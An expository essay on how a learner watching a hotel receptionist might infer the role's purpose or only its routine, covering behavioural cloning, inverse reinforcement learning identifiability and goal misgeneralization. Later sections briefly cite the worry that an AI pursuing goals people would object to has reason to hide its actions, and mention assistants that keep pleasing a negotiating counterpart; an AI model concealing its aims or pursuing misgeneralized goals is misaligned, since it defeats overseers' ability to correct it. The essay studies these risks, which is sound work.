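# What an agent learns about a human role's goals by watching the role and then playing it

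## The question, and three ways to learn a role by watching

People learn much of what they know about jobs, manners and games by watching others and then trying it themselves. Machines increasingly learn in a similar way. Engineers train robots on recordings of human movements, and they train language models, the programs behind chatbots, on enormous amounts of human writing. A learner of this kind may learn what an activity is for, or only how it usually looks and sounds. It is hard to tell which it has learned as long as nothing unusual happens.

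A learner spends a month watching the receptionist at a hotel's front desk. The learner could be a trainee, a robot with a camera, or a program that reads transcripts of what people say at the desk. At the end of the month, either the receptionist leaves and the learner takes over, or the manager sends the learner to stay the night as a guest at a different hotel. In the first case, can the learner get a family into a room when the computer is down? In the second, does it check in, or does it act as a receptionist and ask new arrivals for their surnames?

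O*NET OnLine's *Hotel, Motel, and Resort Desk Clerks*, a page in the US government's catalogue of occupations, lists twenty tasks for the job. Someone who watched a clerk for long enough could see most of them, including greeting guests, assigning rooms, issuing keys, checking credit, calling maintenance, and watering the lobby plants. None of the tasks is to make sure that the guest has somewhere to sleep, and the summary at the top of the page covers that purpose with one word, "accommodate", before listing the means.

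### Role, purpose and surface form

A role is a position in an activity that comes with expected actions and a job to do. Receptionist, guest, teacher, customer, user and assistant are all roles. The purpose of a role is the outcome it exists to bring about, which for a receptionist is a guest settled in a room. The surface form of a role is the wording, manner and routine by which other people recognise someone in it. For a receptionist, this includes wearing a uniform, welcoming guests, asking for a name and a card, and handing over the key.

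Not all sociologists would accept a definition of "role" that includes a job. The encyclopedia article *Role Theory* distinguishes three uses of the word: some authors mean only the social position, some mean the behaviour typical of people in it, and some mean the expectations that others hold about that behaviour. Some also assume that every role serves a function. Since the 1950s, critics have replied that behaviour can persist without being useful to the system around it. They have a point even at a hotel desk, because some of what a receptionist does every evening may be pure habit, and a learner who looked for a reason behind every gesture would infer reasons that don't exist. But a hotel creates the post of receptionist to get something done, so the definition is fairly safe for a job like this one.

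Ordinary speakers seem to draw a similar line between purpose and form. In 2013 Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman proposed that some concepts have a "dual character", with two tests of membership, one based on concrete features and the other on the value those features serve. *Are there really any dual-character concepts?* (Phillips and Plunkett, 2023) describes the central experiment. Participants read about George, who runs studies and analyses data for a company but has no interest in finding the right answers. They then rated their agreement with the statements that there is a sense in which George is a scientist and that ultimately he is not truly one. For descriptions of this type, people tended to agree mildly with both. A person can also lack the concrete features but serve the value. *Dual character concepts in social cognition* (Del Pinal and Reuter, 2016) describes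 a man with no biological children who takes in his brother's abandoned children and works hard to support them. He is clearly not a father in one sense, but he is a true father in another.

Receptionists are an awkward case for this theory. The 2013 experiments included Laura, a pharmacist who fills prescriptions correctly but cares only about the pay, and participants treated such people as full members of their trade. The comparison terms, which supposedly lack a dual character, also included doorman, cashier and waiter, and receptionist surely belongs with them. Del Pinal and Reuter asked 257 people how natural phrases like "a true artist" and "a true doorman" sound. The comparison jobs scored lower on average (4.71 against 5.52 on a seven-point scale), but there was no gap between the two groups' individual ratings. Phillips and Plunkett doubt that there is a special class of dual character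 concepts at all. In their studies, participants could also give the double verdict for comparison terms, given a suitable description. This counts against the theory but does little to undermine the distinction itself, since it suggests that people can judge the holder of almost any role in both ways.

Del Pinal and Reuter argue that commitment to a role's basic function, more than skill at fulfilling it, makes someone a "true" scientist or father. But the purpose of a role, as defined above, is an outcome and doesn't depend on commitment. A bored receptionist who gets every guest into a room has served the purpose. This makes the question easier to ask of machines, because an observer can check where the guest ended up without first deciding whether the machine cares.

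### Three changes that are easy to run together

Someone watching a role sees situations that another person's choices produced, but once they play the role, their own choices decide what comes next. A trainee receptionist who types one wrong date into the booking system gets a screen that the receptionist they watched never had to deal with. The watcher may also have missed the actions that produced what they saw. Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning that trains agents on the behaviour of experts. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes data that record both the situation and the expert's action from data that record only how the situation changed. A trainee watching from the lobby has the second kind, because they see the guest receive a key but have to guess what the receptionist typed.

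Moving from a role to the partner's role is a different case. The receptionist and the guest share some goals, above all that the guest should end up in a room, but each has a separate part, and some of their aims conflict because the guest would like a cheaper rate. In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) adopt the psychologist Michael Tomasello's idea that a child who understands both the joint goal and the separate parts can learn about the partner's part while playing only its own. In role reversal, someone who has played one role in an activity then plays the partner's. Strictly speaking, a learner who only watched the desk and then travels as a guest has not reversed roles, because it has not played either part before.

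Circumstances can also change while the role stays the same. The hotel may be overbooked, the key card machine may be broken, or a guest may arrive at three in the morning with no reservation and no wallet. Trouble at the desk is not unusual. In the survey behind O*NET OnLine's page, 35% of respondents reported conflict situations every day, and 48% said they had a lot of freedom to make decisions, which suggests the job isn't a fixed script.

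When the learner visits another hotel as a guest, it acts instead of watching, stands on the other side of the counter, and is in an unfamiliar building. Because all three change at once, we can't tell from a bad visit alone which change caused the failure. A smooth visit also proves less than it seems to, because a learner that watched a reception desk for a month also saw several hundred guests check in and could simply be copying them.

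### Copying the actions, inferring the goal, predicting the person

Two technical terms help in describing what a learner might take from the month. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write it as π(u | x), the probability of taking action u in state x. A reward function, R(x, u), gives a number to each action in each state and serves as the formal stand-in for a goal. The agent's aim is to make the expected total as large as possible:

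R(x₀, u₀) + γR(x₁, u₁) + γ²R(x₂, u₂) + …

The discount factor γ is at most 1, and the smaller it is, the less later rewards count. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives numerical rewards as it acts and finds a good policy by trial and error. Someone who only watches, for example by observing the receptionist with guests, doesn't receive these rewards.

The simplest approach is to leave out the goal and copy the actions. In behavioural cloning, the learner collects pairs of situations and the demonstrator's actions in them, then fits a policy to those pairs. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this as ordinary supervised learning, in which a program adjusts the policy to minimise the average difference between its actions and the expert's across the demonstrations. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*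 (2026) points out that the method requires neither a reward function nor knowledge of how the surroundings work, which makes it easier to apply. It does assume that the expert acts well, so the policy picks up the receptionist's bad habits along with the good ones. After a month, the cloned policy connects "guest gives surname" with "type surname", but it need not contain any representation of a guest who wants a bed.

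Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the expert's goal by looking for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis contrast this with copying, which is about "how" the expert behaves rather than "why". In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) reduce most methods to a loop. The learner starts with a guess at the reward function, often a weighted sum of features that a designer has chosen. For the desk, these might be whether the guest has a room, whether the bill is right and how long the queue is. The learner works out the best behaviour under that guess, compares it with what the expert did, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats. Once the weights settle, it can use the reward function to find its own policy, usually by practising.

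The extra work helps when the environment changes. Arora and Doshi give this as a main attraction of inverse reinforcement learning, since a small change can make a learned policy unusable but leave the reward function intact. Suppose the hotel buys new booking software. The cloned policy consists of keystrokes for the old program, so it no longer works. A reward for settled guests and correct bills still applies, and the learner only has to find out which buttons to press now. But learning the goal isn't always better. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) advises asking whether the reward or the policy is the more compact description of the behaviour. "Get each guest into a suitable room" is far shorter than a list of everything a receptionist might do to achieve it. For the way the receptionist folds the bill into its envelope, it is shorter to describe the action itself.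 Inverse reinforcement learning also has the well-known weakness that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour.

Language models learn by prediction. In pre-training, developers give the model a vast collection of text and train it to predict, over and over, what comes next. Such a collection will contain check-in dialogues, complaints about hotels, staff manuals and novels with receptionists in them. To predict the reply to "Do you have a reservation?" it helps to have worked out who is speaking. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. A person who is formal at work and casual with friends still has a single persona, and the persona together with the situation predicts what the person will do. One can write the idea as a sum over the kinds of people who might be speaking:

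P(next words | text) = Σ P(next words | persona, text) × P(persona | text)

Nobody programs this sum into a model. The hypothesis is that training on prediction pushes the model towards something that behaves like it.

Learning to predict text is formally close to behavioural cloning, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the action. The difference is the variety of people. A program that clones one receptionist only has to copy that person's habits. A language model has practised predicting the lines of thousands of receptionists and thousands of guests, and it predicts better if it keeps track of what sort of person is talking. It is still an open question whether it also keeps track of what that person is trying to get done.

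In post-training, developers then train this general predictor to behave as a helpful assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises one account in which pre-training teaches the model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, the Assistant is a role like any other, with the user as its partner.

### Why watching may not tell purpose from form

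Suppose the learner watched 600 arrivals over a month, all ordinary. One possible reward function gives a point for each guest who ends up settled in a room. Another gives a point each time the receptionist completes the routine of greeting, registration and key. Both give 600 points for the month, because on an ordinary evening guests get into their rooms through that routine. Nothing in the record favours either function, and a learner with either goal would have behaved just as the receptionist did.

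If a pipe bursts in room 214 after the computer has assigned it to a guest, a learner whose goal is to follow the routine still greets the guest and hands over the key. A learner whose goal is to get the guest settled looks for another room. When a guest who has already checked in by phone walks past the desk towards the lift, the first learner calls the guest back to register, and the second says good evening.

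The tie is not always so complete. A real month might include a burst pipe, and then the record does carry some information. A human trainee also arrives knowing why people go to hotels and would never mistake the routine for the point of the job. Such prior knowledge can settle what the observations leave open, but until a pipe bursts, the manager cannot tell a trainee who understands the job from a mimic who doesn't.

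Machine-learning researchers call the mimic's error goal misgeneralization, in which a learner in a new situation competently pursues a goal that fitted its training situations but was not the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) described it for agents that learn from reward, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extended the definition to learners of any kind. The later definition requires only that the learner's behaviour fits the wrong goal and that it had the abilities to achieve the right one. The learner need not have an inner desire or even a stored representation of the goal. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) names two conditions, at least one of which must hold. Either the training situations lacked variety, or a proxy matched the goal in training but diverged from it afterwards, and the 600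 ordinary arrivals meet both conditions.

Incompetence is a different failure, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the difference matters in practice. A learner who jams the key-card machine in an unfamiliar hotel lacks skill and will gain it with practice. The learner who hands over the key to the flooded room is already skilled, and more skill may only make the wrong goal easier to reach. A test of whether someone has learned the purpose of a role therefore needs a situation in which purpose and form call for different actions, and a learner capable of either one. The manager has to know that the learner can look up a free room before drawing conclusions from what it does about room 214.

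## What theory says can be inferred about a role's goal

A learner who watches a month of ordinary check-ins can't tell whether the receptionist is trying to settle guests or to complete a routine. For about 25 years, theorists of inverse reinforcement learning have studied what a learner still couldn't know with an unlimited record and perfect reasoning. Some of the remaining uncertainty is harmless, but some of it is the same uncertainty about whether the receptionist is pursuing the role's purpose or only its form.

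### The problem in symbols

The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has states s (such as "guest waiting" and "guest in a room"), actions a, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Robotics texts write x and u for s and a. The discount factor γ is always below 1 here. The reward can depend on an action's result as well as the action itself, so its full form is R(s, a, s′). For example, handing over a key can earn 10 if the guest ends up in a room and nothing if the room is flooded.

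For a given policy π, the value V(s) of a state is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there on. Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a once and follows π afterwards:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum is over all possible next states. A policy π is optimal if the action it selects is always at least as good as any alternative, meaning Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a.

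Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function R and looks for an optimal policy π. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), using the same inequalities to characterise all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In their formulation, the reward depends only on the state. Oh's university lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive that the immediate reward then drops out of the comparison between actions, so only the states the actions lead to matter.

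Many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere passes for any policy, because all policies then earn the same reward. Any reward that passes also passes when doubled.

Real receptionists make mistakes, and those mistakes are evidence about their goals. Under a common assumption called Boltzmann rationality, the expert takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The smaller β is, the more often the expert picks a worse action. For a given β, how often they pick the second-best action shows how much worse it is than the best. Under another common assumption, maximal causal entropy, the expert also gets a bonus for varying their actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,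 prove that under either assumption an endless record of the expert's behaviour determines the reward function except for two kinds of change, potential shaping and redistribution over next states.

### Potential shaping, which changes no optimal policy

Potential shaping attaches a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward at each step:

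R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the state "guest registered" has a potential of 5, every other state has 0, and γ is 0.9. The agent gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 when the guest registers and loses 5 when the guest moves on to the room. The loss comes one step later, so its discounted value at the start is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which cancels the gain. Keeping the guest at the desk forever doesn't help, because the agent loses 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 at each further step, and the discounted total of these losses is also 4.5.

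The same thing happens on any path through any set of states:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

When the shaping terms are added up along a path, every potential after the first cancels except the last term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), which shrinks towards zero. Every path from s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. The calculation doesn't use the transition probabilities, so the result also holds after the computer breaks or the lift stops. In any hotel, then, a learner that infers a shaped version of the receptionist's reward instead of the reward itself will still do what the receptionist would have wanted.

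The learner does need to use the same discount factor. If it is less patient and uses γ = 0.8, the later deduction of 5 counts as only 4 at the start, so registering a guest yields a net gain of 0.5. With a potential of 1,000, the gain would be 100, which far outweighs a 10-point reward for settling anyone. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that knows the reward only up to shaping has no guarantee of acting well under any other discount factor, unless actions don't affect what happens next.

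### Redistribution over next states, and the broken computer

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, introduced the other kind of change. Redistribution over next states moves reward between the possible results of an action, so long as the average stays the same for every state and action:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) × R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × R₂(s, a, s′)

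The average reward stays the same if one result's reward rises and another's falls, as long as the two changes cancel when weighted by the results' probabilities. A result that never happens can have any reward, because it contributes nothing to the average.

In the hotel the agent watches, the receptionist can either use the computer, which settles a waiting guest with probability 1, or walk the guest up to look for a free room, which settles the guest with probability 0.5. The purpose reward is 10 if the guest ends up settled and 0 otherwise. The form reward is 10 for using the computer and 5 for walking the guest up, whether or not the guest ends up settled.

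| Action and result | Chance in the watched hotel | Chance with a broken computer | Purpose reward | Form reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, guest settled | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Computer, guest not settled | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Walk, guest settled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Walk, guest not settled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |

In the watched hotel, using the computer earns 10 on average and walking earns 5, whichever reward is the true one. A perfect receptionist therefore uses the computer every time under either reward. A Boltzmann-rational receptionist with β = 0.2, who sometimes makes mistakes, uses the computer for about 73% of guests and walks the other 27% up, again under either reward. Even a very long record of the receptionist's choices would therefore not help the learner tell which reward is the true one.

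Then the computer breaks and no longer settles anyone. The learner with the form reward still expects 10 from using the computer and 5 from walking, so it uses the computer and earns 0 under the purpose reward. The learner with the purpose reward expects 0 from the computer and 5 from walking, so it walks the guest up and earns 5. Both learners know that the computer is broken and plan perfectly. They differ only in their goals, and they could not have told those goals apart from what they watched in the hotel.

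A modeller could also describe the breakdown as a new state, "screen dark", instead of a change in the probabilities. But if that state never came up during the month, the record still contains no information about the rewards in it.

### No guarantee in a new setting

This ambiguity doesn't matter to a learner that takes over the same desk with the same equipment. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining reward functions lead to the same result in the intended use. They do in the watched setting, at least when one of the two noisy models describes the expert correctly, because shaping and redistribution leave the ranking of all policies unchanged.

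Skalse and Abate (2023) prove a lemma in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* showing that the problem in the hotel example is general, not limited to numbers chosen to produce a tie. If a learner relies on a model of the expert in which redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged, it cannot be sure of finding the right optimal policies under any transition probabilities other than the ones under which it watched the expert. This applies to perfect optimality and both of the noisy models.

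In that paper they presumed that a small change in the transition probabilities would do little damage. Their longer 2024 study shows that this is not guaranteed. Skalse and Abate measure how differently two reward functions rank policies on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means opposite rankings. If the probabilities change at all, even in a single state, some pairs of reward functions that fit the old behaviour are at distance 1 in the new setting.

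They illustrate this with an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to step right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any move that ends further left. A second gives −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal step right, with the signs reversed for steps left. On the slippery grid, trying to go right yields an average reward of 1 under both, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Once the floor is dry and every step goes straight, the agent goes right under the first reward function and left under the second.

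These are worst cases, because the theorem proves only that a badly wrong reward function is among the candidates, and a learner may never choose it. Whether it does can depend on what it assumes beforehand. Suppose it assumes that receptionists care only about where guests end up. That rules out the form reward, which is given for an action regardless of its result. The receptionist prefers the computer, which always works, to walking the guest up, which works half the time, so a settled guest must be worth more than an unsettled one. The learner will therefore walk the guest up when the computer breaks. The assumption is plausible for a hotel desk but poor for a religious ceremony, where the routine may be much of the point. The learner also can't get the assumption from the record, which doesn't settle whether it is true.

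### Watching several experts

An observer could instead watch the receptionist on an evening when the computer is down. With the same β of 0.2, a receptionist with the purpose reward would then walk about 73% of guests up, and one with the form reward only 27%. A few dozen guests would probably be enough to tell which reward the receptionist has.

Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch (2021) worked out when two experts with the same reward function, each acting in a different setting, are enough to identify it. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned that condition into one that is easier to check in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In this line of work, the reward r(s, a) depends only on the state and the action. The problem of redistribution returns through potential shaping even though the reward does not depend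 on the next state, because the shaping term must use the next state's average potential, which depends on the transition probabilities.

The hotel example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the purpose reward gives 10 for the state "guest settled", and that state has a potential of 10 while all others have 0. Leaving discounting aside, shaping adds 10 × 1 to using the computer and 10 × 0.5 to walking, and removes the 10 for a settled guest. The resulting reward function gives 10 for using the computer, 5 for walking and 0 for a settled guest, which is the form reward. So the claim that shaping is harmless holds only if the reward function can distinguish between the results of an action.

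For an expert who follows the maximal causal entropy model, Rolland and colleagues write the rewards that fit as

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′)

Here λ is the weight on varied behaviour, and v can be any function of the state. One expert at a desk with 20 states therefore leaves 20 numbers free. A second expert in another hotel adds 20 more, but both formulas must now give the same reward, which yields one equation for every state and action. The rank of this system is the number of independent equations. If it is 39, one less than the number of unknowns, the learner can recover the reward function up to an added constant, which affects no choice. If the rank is lower, it can't. The same actions must therefore have such different effects in the two hotels that no adjustment of the rewards, other than adding a constant, would fit both experts. If the hotels work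 alike, the second expert adds no new constraints on the rewards.

The experts can sometimes work in the same place. Two receptionists at the same desk can be enough if one is more patient than the other and their actions have sufficiently different effects.

Rolland and colleagues prove that, however many experts are observed, the reward function stays ambiguous if the state includes something that changes regardless of what the expert does, such as the weather or a room rate set by head office. A receptionist who loves rain and one who hates it behave the same way because neither can affect the weather. For the same reason, the ambiguity is harmless at the desk. It could start to matter if the learner were promoted to manager and could set the room rate, because it could not have learned which rate receptionists wanted from years of watching them.

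### Experts who are only nearly optimal

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. With a finite record, the learner can only find a reward function under which the experts are nearly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a small example of how badly such a reward function can fail.

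Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, two actions and a true reward of 1 per step in the good state. The learner watches one expert in each of two settings. In the first, the next state is bad with probability 0.75, whatever the expert does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it very slightly. Both experts act optimally for the true reward, but because their actions hardly affect the next state, they are also nearly optimal for the opposite reward, which pays −1 in the good state. The slight exception satisfies the rank condition, so in theory the two settings identify the reward. A learner with a finite record can still infer the opposite reward, and in a third setting, where actions do matter, it will then steer towards the bad state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour put the resulting loss at about 4.81.

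If a hotel's software assigns every room automatically, the receptionist's choices make so little difference that they reveal little about what the receptionist wants. Observing a second hotel with nearly the same software would add little more information.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two settings are, based on the angles between the sets of reward changes that each leaves undetected. If the angles are large enough, a reward function under which both experts are nearly optimal will transfer to any new setting with limited loss. They also prove that a reward learned from one expert can transfer to settings that differ only slightly from the watched one. This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's finding that even a small change can reverse the ranking of policies. The results probably differ because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour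 limit the size of the rewards, so a small mismatch between settings does little damage. Skalse and Abate set no limit, so a small mismatch multiplied by an enormous potential can outweigh the rest of the reward.

### Choosing which evenings to watch

If different settings reveal different things, a learner does better by choosing which settings to watch. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give a method for this in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner first cycles through all the available settings to get a rough estimate of the reward function. It then asks for demonstrations in the setting where it would learn most about the parts it is still unsure of. They prove that, after the opening phase, the worst loss across the available settings shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations.

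They tried it on 100 random mazes of 49 squares, with the expert's reward at three goal squares. A version without the opening phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes that nobody could solve. When walls cut off every goal but left the rest of the maze open, the expert wandered at random, which showed that no ordinary square was worth more than another. Similarly, a trainee receptionist might learn something from an evening when the hotel is full and nobody can get a room.

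Villin and colleagues also compared copying actions with inferring goals. They gave learners 100 demonstrations in small artificial worlds, some of which were much more alike than others, and then tested them in 1,000 new worlds. On their measure of worst loss, where lower is better, the learner that chose which worlds to watch, without an opening phase, scored 12.6, and the one that took the worlds in turn scored 19.6. With demonstrations from a single world, inverse reinforcement learning scored 24.4 and behavioural cloning scored 20.0. Arora and Doshi gave transfer to changed surroundings as a main attraction of inferring the reward, but in this experiment inferring it did better than copying only when the learner had seen enough variety.

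Villin and colleagues show that even with the best choice of settings, an error can remain however many demonstrations the learner collects. This can happen when a new setting depends on a part of the reward that none of the available settings reveals. The worlds they use are small, and their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

### Telling goals from mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the learner knows how the expert's behaviour relates to the expert's goal, apart from some noise. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which stands for everything that turns the goal into behaviour, including bad habits and false beliefs. The planner maps the reward function to a policy, p(R) = π. The learner sees only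 π and has to infer both p and R.

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Consider three accounts of the same receptionist. In the first, they want guests to have rooms and are fairly good at arranging it. In the second, they want to make exactly the movements they make, and they succeed perfectly. In the third, they want guests to sleep in the street, but they are so consistently wrong about how to achieve this that every guest gets a room. All three accounts predict the same behaviour, both on ordinary evenings and when the computer is down, so watching the receptionist in more settings, which helped so much before, does not help distinguish them.

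Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the two accounts that most people would dismiss as far-fetched. They measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Once a program contains the policy, the love-of-movement account takes only a few more lines, which give 1 point for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. Two minus signs, one in front of the goal and one in front of the planner, turn the sensible account into the perverse one. They also argue, without a proof, that the sensible account is longer than the love-of-movement one, because it has to specify which mistakes people make, when and how badly. "Get each guest into a room" is a short goal, but the account must also describe the person pursuing it.

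The result depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, but I find no serious escape in that direction.

 Ordinary languages can all express these steps briefly.

People nevertheless judge one another's goals every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that a learner given a few of these assumptions might be able to infer the rest. A 2023 theorem by Skalse and Abate suggests that the assumptions can be modest. If the receptionist tries every action now and then but takes the best one more often than any other, a learner that wrongly assumes the receptionist is Boltzmann-rational will still find the correct optimal policies for the setting it watched. This guarantee does not hold for a learner that assumes the receptionist always acts optimally.

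The assumption rules out a receptionist who wants guests in the street, who would be choosing badly most of the time. It doesn't rule out one who loves the routine, because on an ordinary evening the routine is also the best way to settle a guest. The assumption also fails when mistakes are systematic. If the receptionist gives most guests the noisy room by the lift out of habit, the learner will conclude that the receptionist wants this. It will draw the same conclusion if the receptionist has a good reason that the record doesn't show, such as knowing that the other rooms have no heating.

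### From idealised experts to real learners

The negative results apply beyond the algorithms they were written for. If two goals produce the same record, any learner that has only the record, whether a trainee, a robot or a language model, receives the same input in both cases. Neither more data of the same kind nor more intelligence can help it distinguish the goals. An explanation, such as a receptionist saying "I must find this family a bed", is better evidence than a keystroke, but the learner still has to assume that the receptionist means it.

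The positive results are harder to apply. They assume that the experts share one reward function, but two receptionists at different hotels may not. They also assume that the learner knows how each setting responds to every action. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can change the rank, and nobody could write down all the states of a real front desk. The theorems also address only how to identify the expert's goal, not whether the learner should adopt it.

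The theoretical results also don't predict which of the goals that fit the evidence equally well a real learner will adopt. That depends on what the learner starts with and how its training works, and experiments are needed to find out.

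## Whose goal the learner takes on

Even a learner that works out exactly what a person wants still has to form a goal of its own, and knowing the person's goal doesn't determine what that should be. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning. Through inverse reinforcement learning, the robot can correctly infer that the person wants coffee. But if it adopts the inferred reward function as its own, it will want coffee for itself, when the person would prefer that it bring them a cup.

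### Three readings of a watched goal

Let c(i) be 1 if individual i has coffee and 0 otherwise. The robot has inferred that the person acts to raise c(person). It could turn this into a reward of its own in at least three ways:

- Serving: the robot's reward is c(person), so it wants the watched person to have coffee.
- Adopting: the robot's reward is c(robot), so it wants coffee for itself.
- Impartial: the robot's reward is the sum of c(i) over everyone, so it treats coffee as good whoever drinks it.

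Watching the person more can sometimes reduce ambiguity about their reward, but it doesn't settle which of the three rewards the robot takes on. The robot could end up with any of them even if it is certain what the person wants. Which one it gets depends on what its designer chooses or what its training happens to produce.

In the talk *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, Russell (2023) separates goals for which this choice matters from goals for which it doesn't. Some goals are "common", such as painting a wall or limiting climate change, because everyone who has the goal is content no matter who achieves it. Others are "indexical", such as drinking coffee or ruling the universe, because it matters who drinks the coffee or rules the universe. A robot that copies people's common goals will do what they want almost by accident. But Russell worries that people have many indexical goals,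 and that a system that learns those by imitation becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. In a written statement on a US Senate website, Russell expects language models to acquire human-like objectives in this way, though nobody can determine which ones.

A model can also know what people want without pursuing it. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan (2024), who co-wrote the coffee example and later led safety work at Google DeepMind, describes changing her mind about this. Around 2015 she worried that a robot told to clean a room would clear away a house of cards because it wouldn't know that anyone cared about it. By 2024 the company's Gemini model did know this. But engineers had no reliable way to extract that knowledge and make it the target of training, so they trained models on a reward estimated from human feedback. Dragan points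 out that a model that pursues a goal while knowing people would object has a reason to hide what it is doing, unlike a model that has misunderstood what they want.

### Agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons

Philosophers have a similar distinction. Thomas Nagel drew it in 1970 and Derek Parfit gave it its current name in 1984, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. Nagel writes a reason as a general principle about any person p and any act A. The reason is agent-relative if the principle's condition refers back to p, and agent-neutral if it doesn't. "If A will make p's friend happy, p has reason to promote A" is therefore agent-relative, but changing "p's friend" to "someone" makes it agent-neutral. For Parfit, an agent-neutral theory gives everyone the same aims, and an agent-relative theory gives different people different ones. Egoism is agent-relative,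 and the usual form of utilitarianism is agent-neutral.

The adopting robot follows an agent-relative principle: "if A gets p coffee, p has reason to promote A". The person follows the same principle, so the two compete if only one cup is left. The impartial robot follows an agent-neutral principle.

The goal of serving someone can be agent-neutral or agent-relative. "If A gets Stuart coffee, p has reason to promote A" is agent-neutral by Nagel's test because the condition doesn't refer back to p, and every robot that follows it works for Stuart. "If A gets coffee for the person p works for, p has reason to promote A" is agent-relative, and two robots with different employers might compete for the same coffee. A company that sells robots to different customers presumably needs the agent-relative form.

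### The price of a room

A guest values a room at 150, and providing it costs the hotel 60. The receptionist asks for 120. The learner has watched many guests bargain this down to 80 and infers that guests want to gain as much as they can by paying less. Suppose the receptionist owns the hotel and keeps the profit. At a price P, the guest gains 150 − P and the hotel gains P − 60, so the two gains always add up to 90.

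An adopting learner wants to gain as much as it can for itself, while an impartial learner wants whoever plays the guest to pay little. As guests, both bargain the price down to 80, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. Their behavior differs once they move behind the counter.

| Learner's role | Learner's goal | Price | Guest's gain | Hotel's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest | Adopting | 80 | 70 | 20 |
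| Guest | Impartial | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| Receptionist | Adopting | 120 | 30 | 60 |
| Receptionist | Impartial | 80 | 70 | 20 |

The adopting learner now gains from a high price, so it holds out for 120. The impartial learner still wants the guest to pay little, so it offers 80 before the guest has asked, which costs the hotel 40. It also has no reason to stop at 80. At 60 the hotel makes no profit, and if the learner gives the room away, the hotel loses 60 per guest. This is a case of goal carry-over, in which a learner keeps pursuing one role's goal after moving into another. Assistants that keep pleasing the other party when they should be bargaining with it may be doing something similar.

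The result depends on how the learner describes the goal. If the adopting learner had inferred "I pay little for my room", it couldn't use that goal behind the counter, where it isn't paying for a room. An impartial learner that cared about everyone's gains would have no preference about the price, since the gains total 90 either way. The watched guests can't have had this impartial goal, or they wouldn't have haggled.

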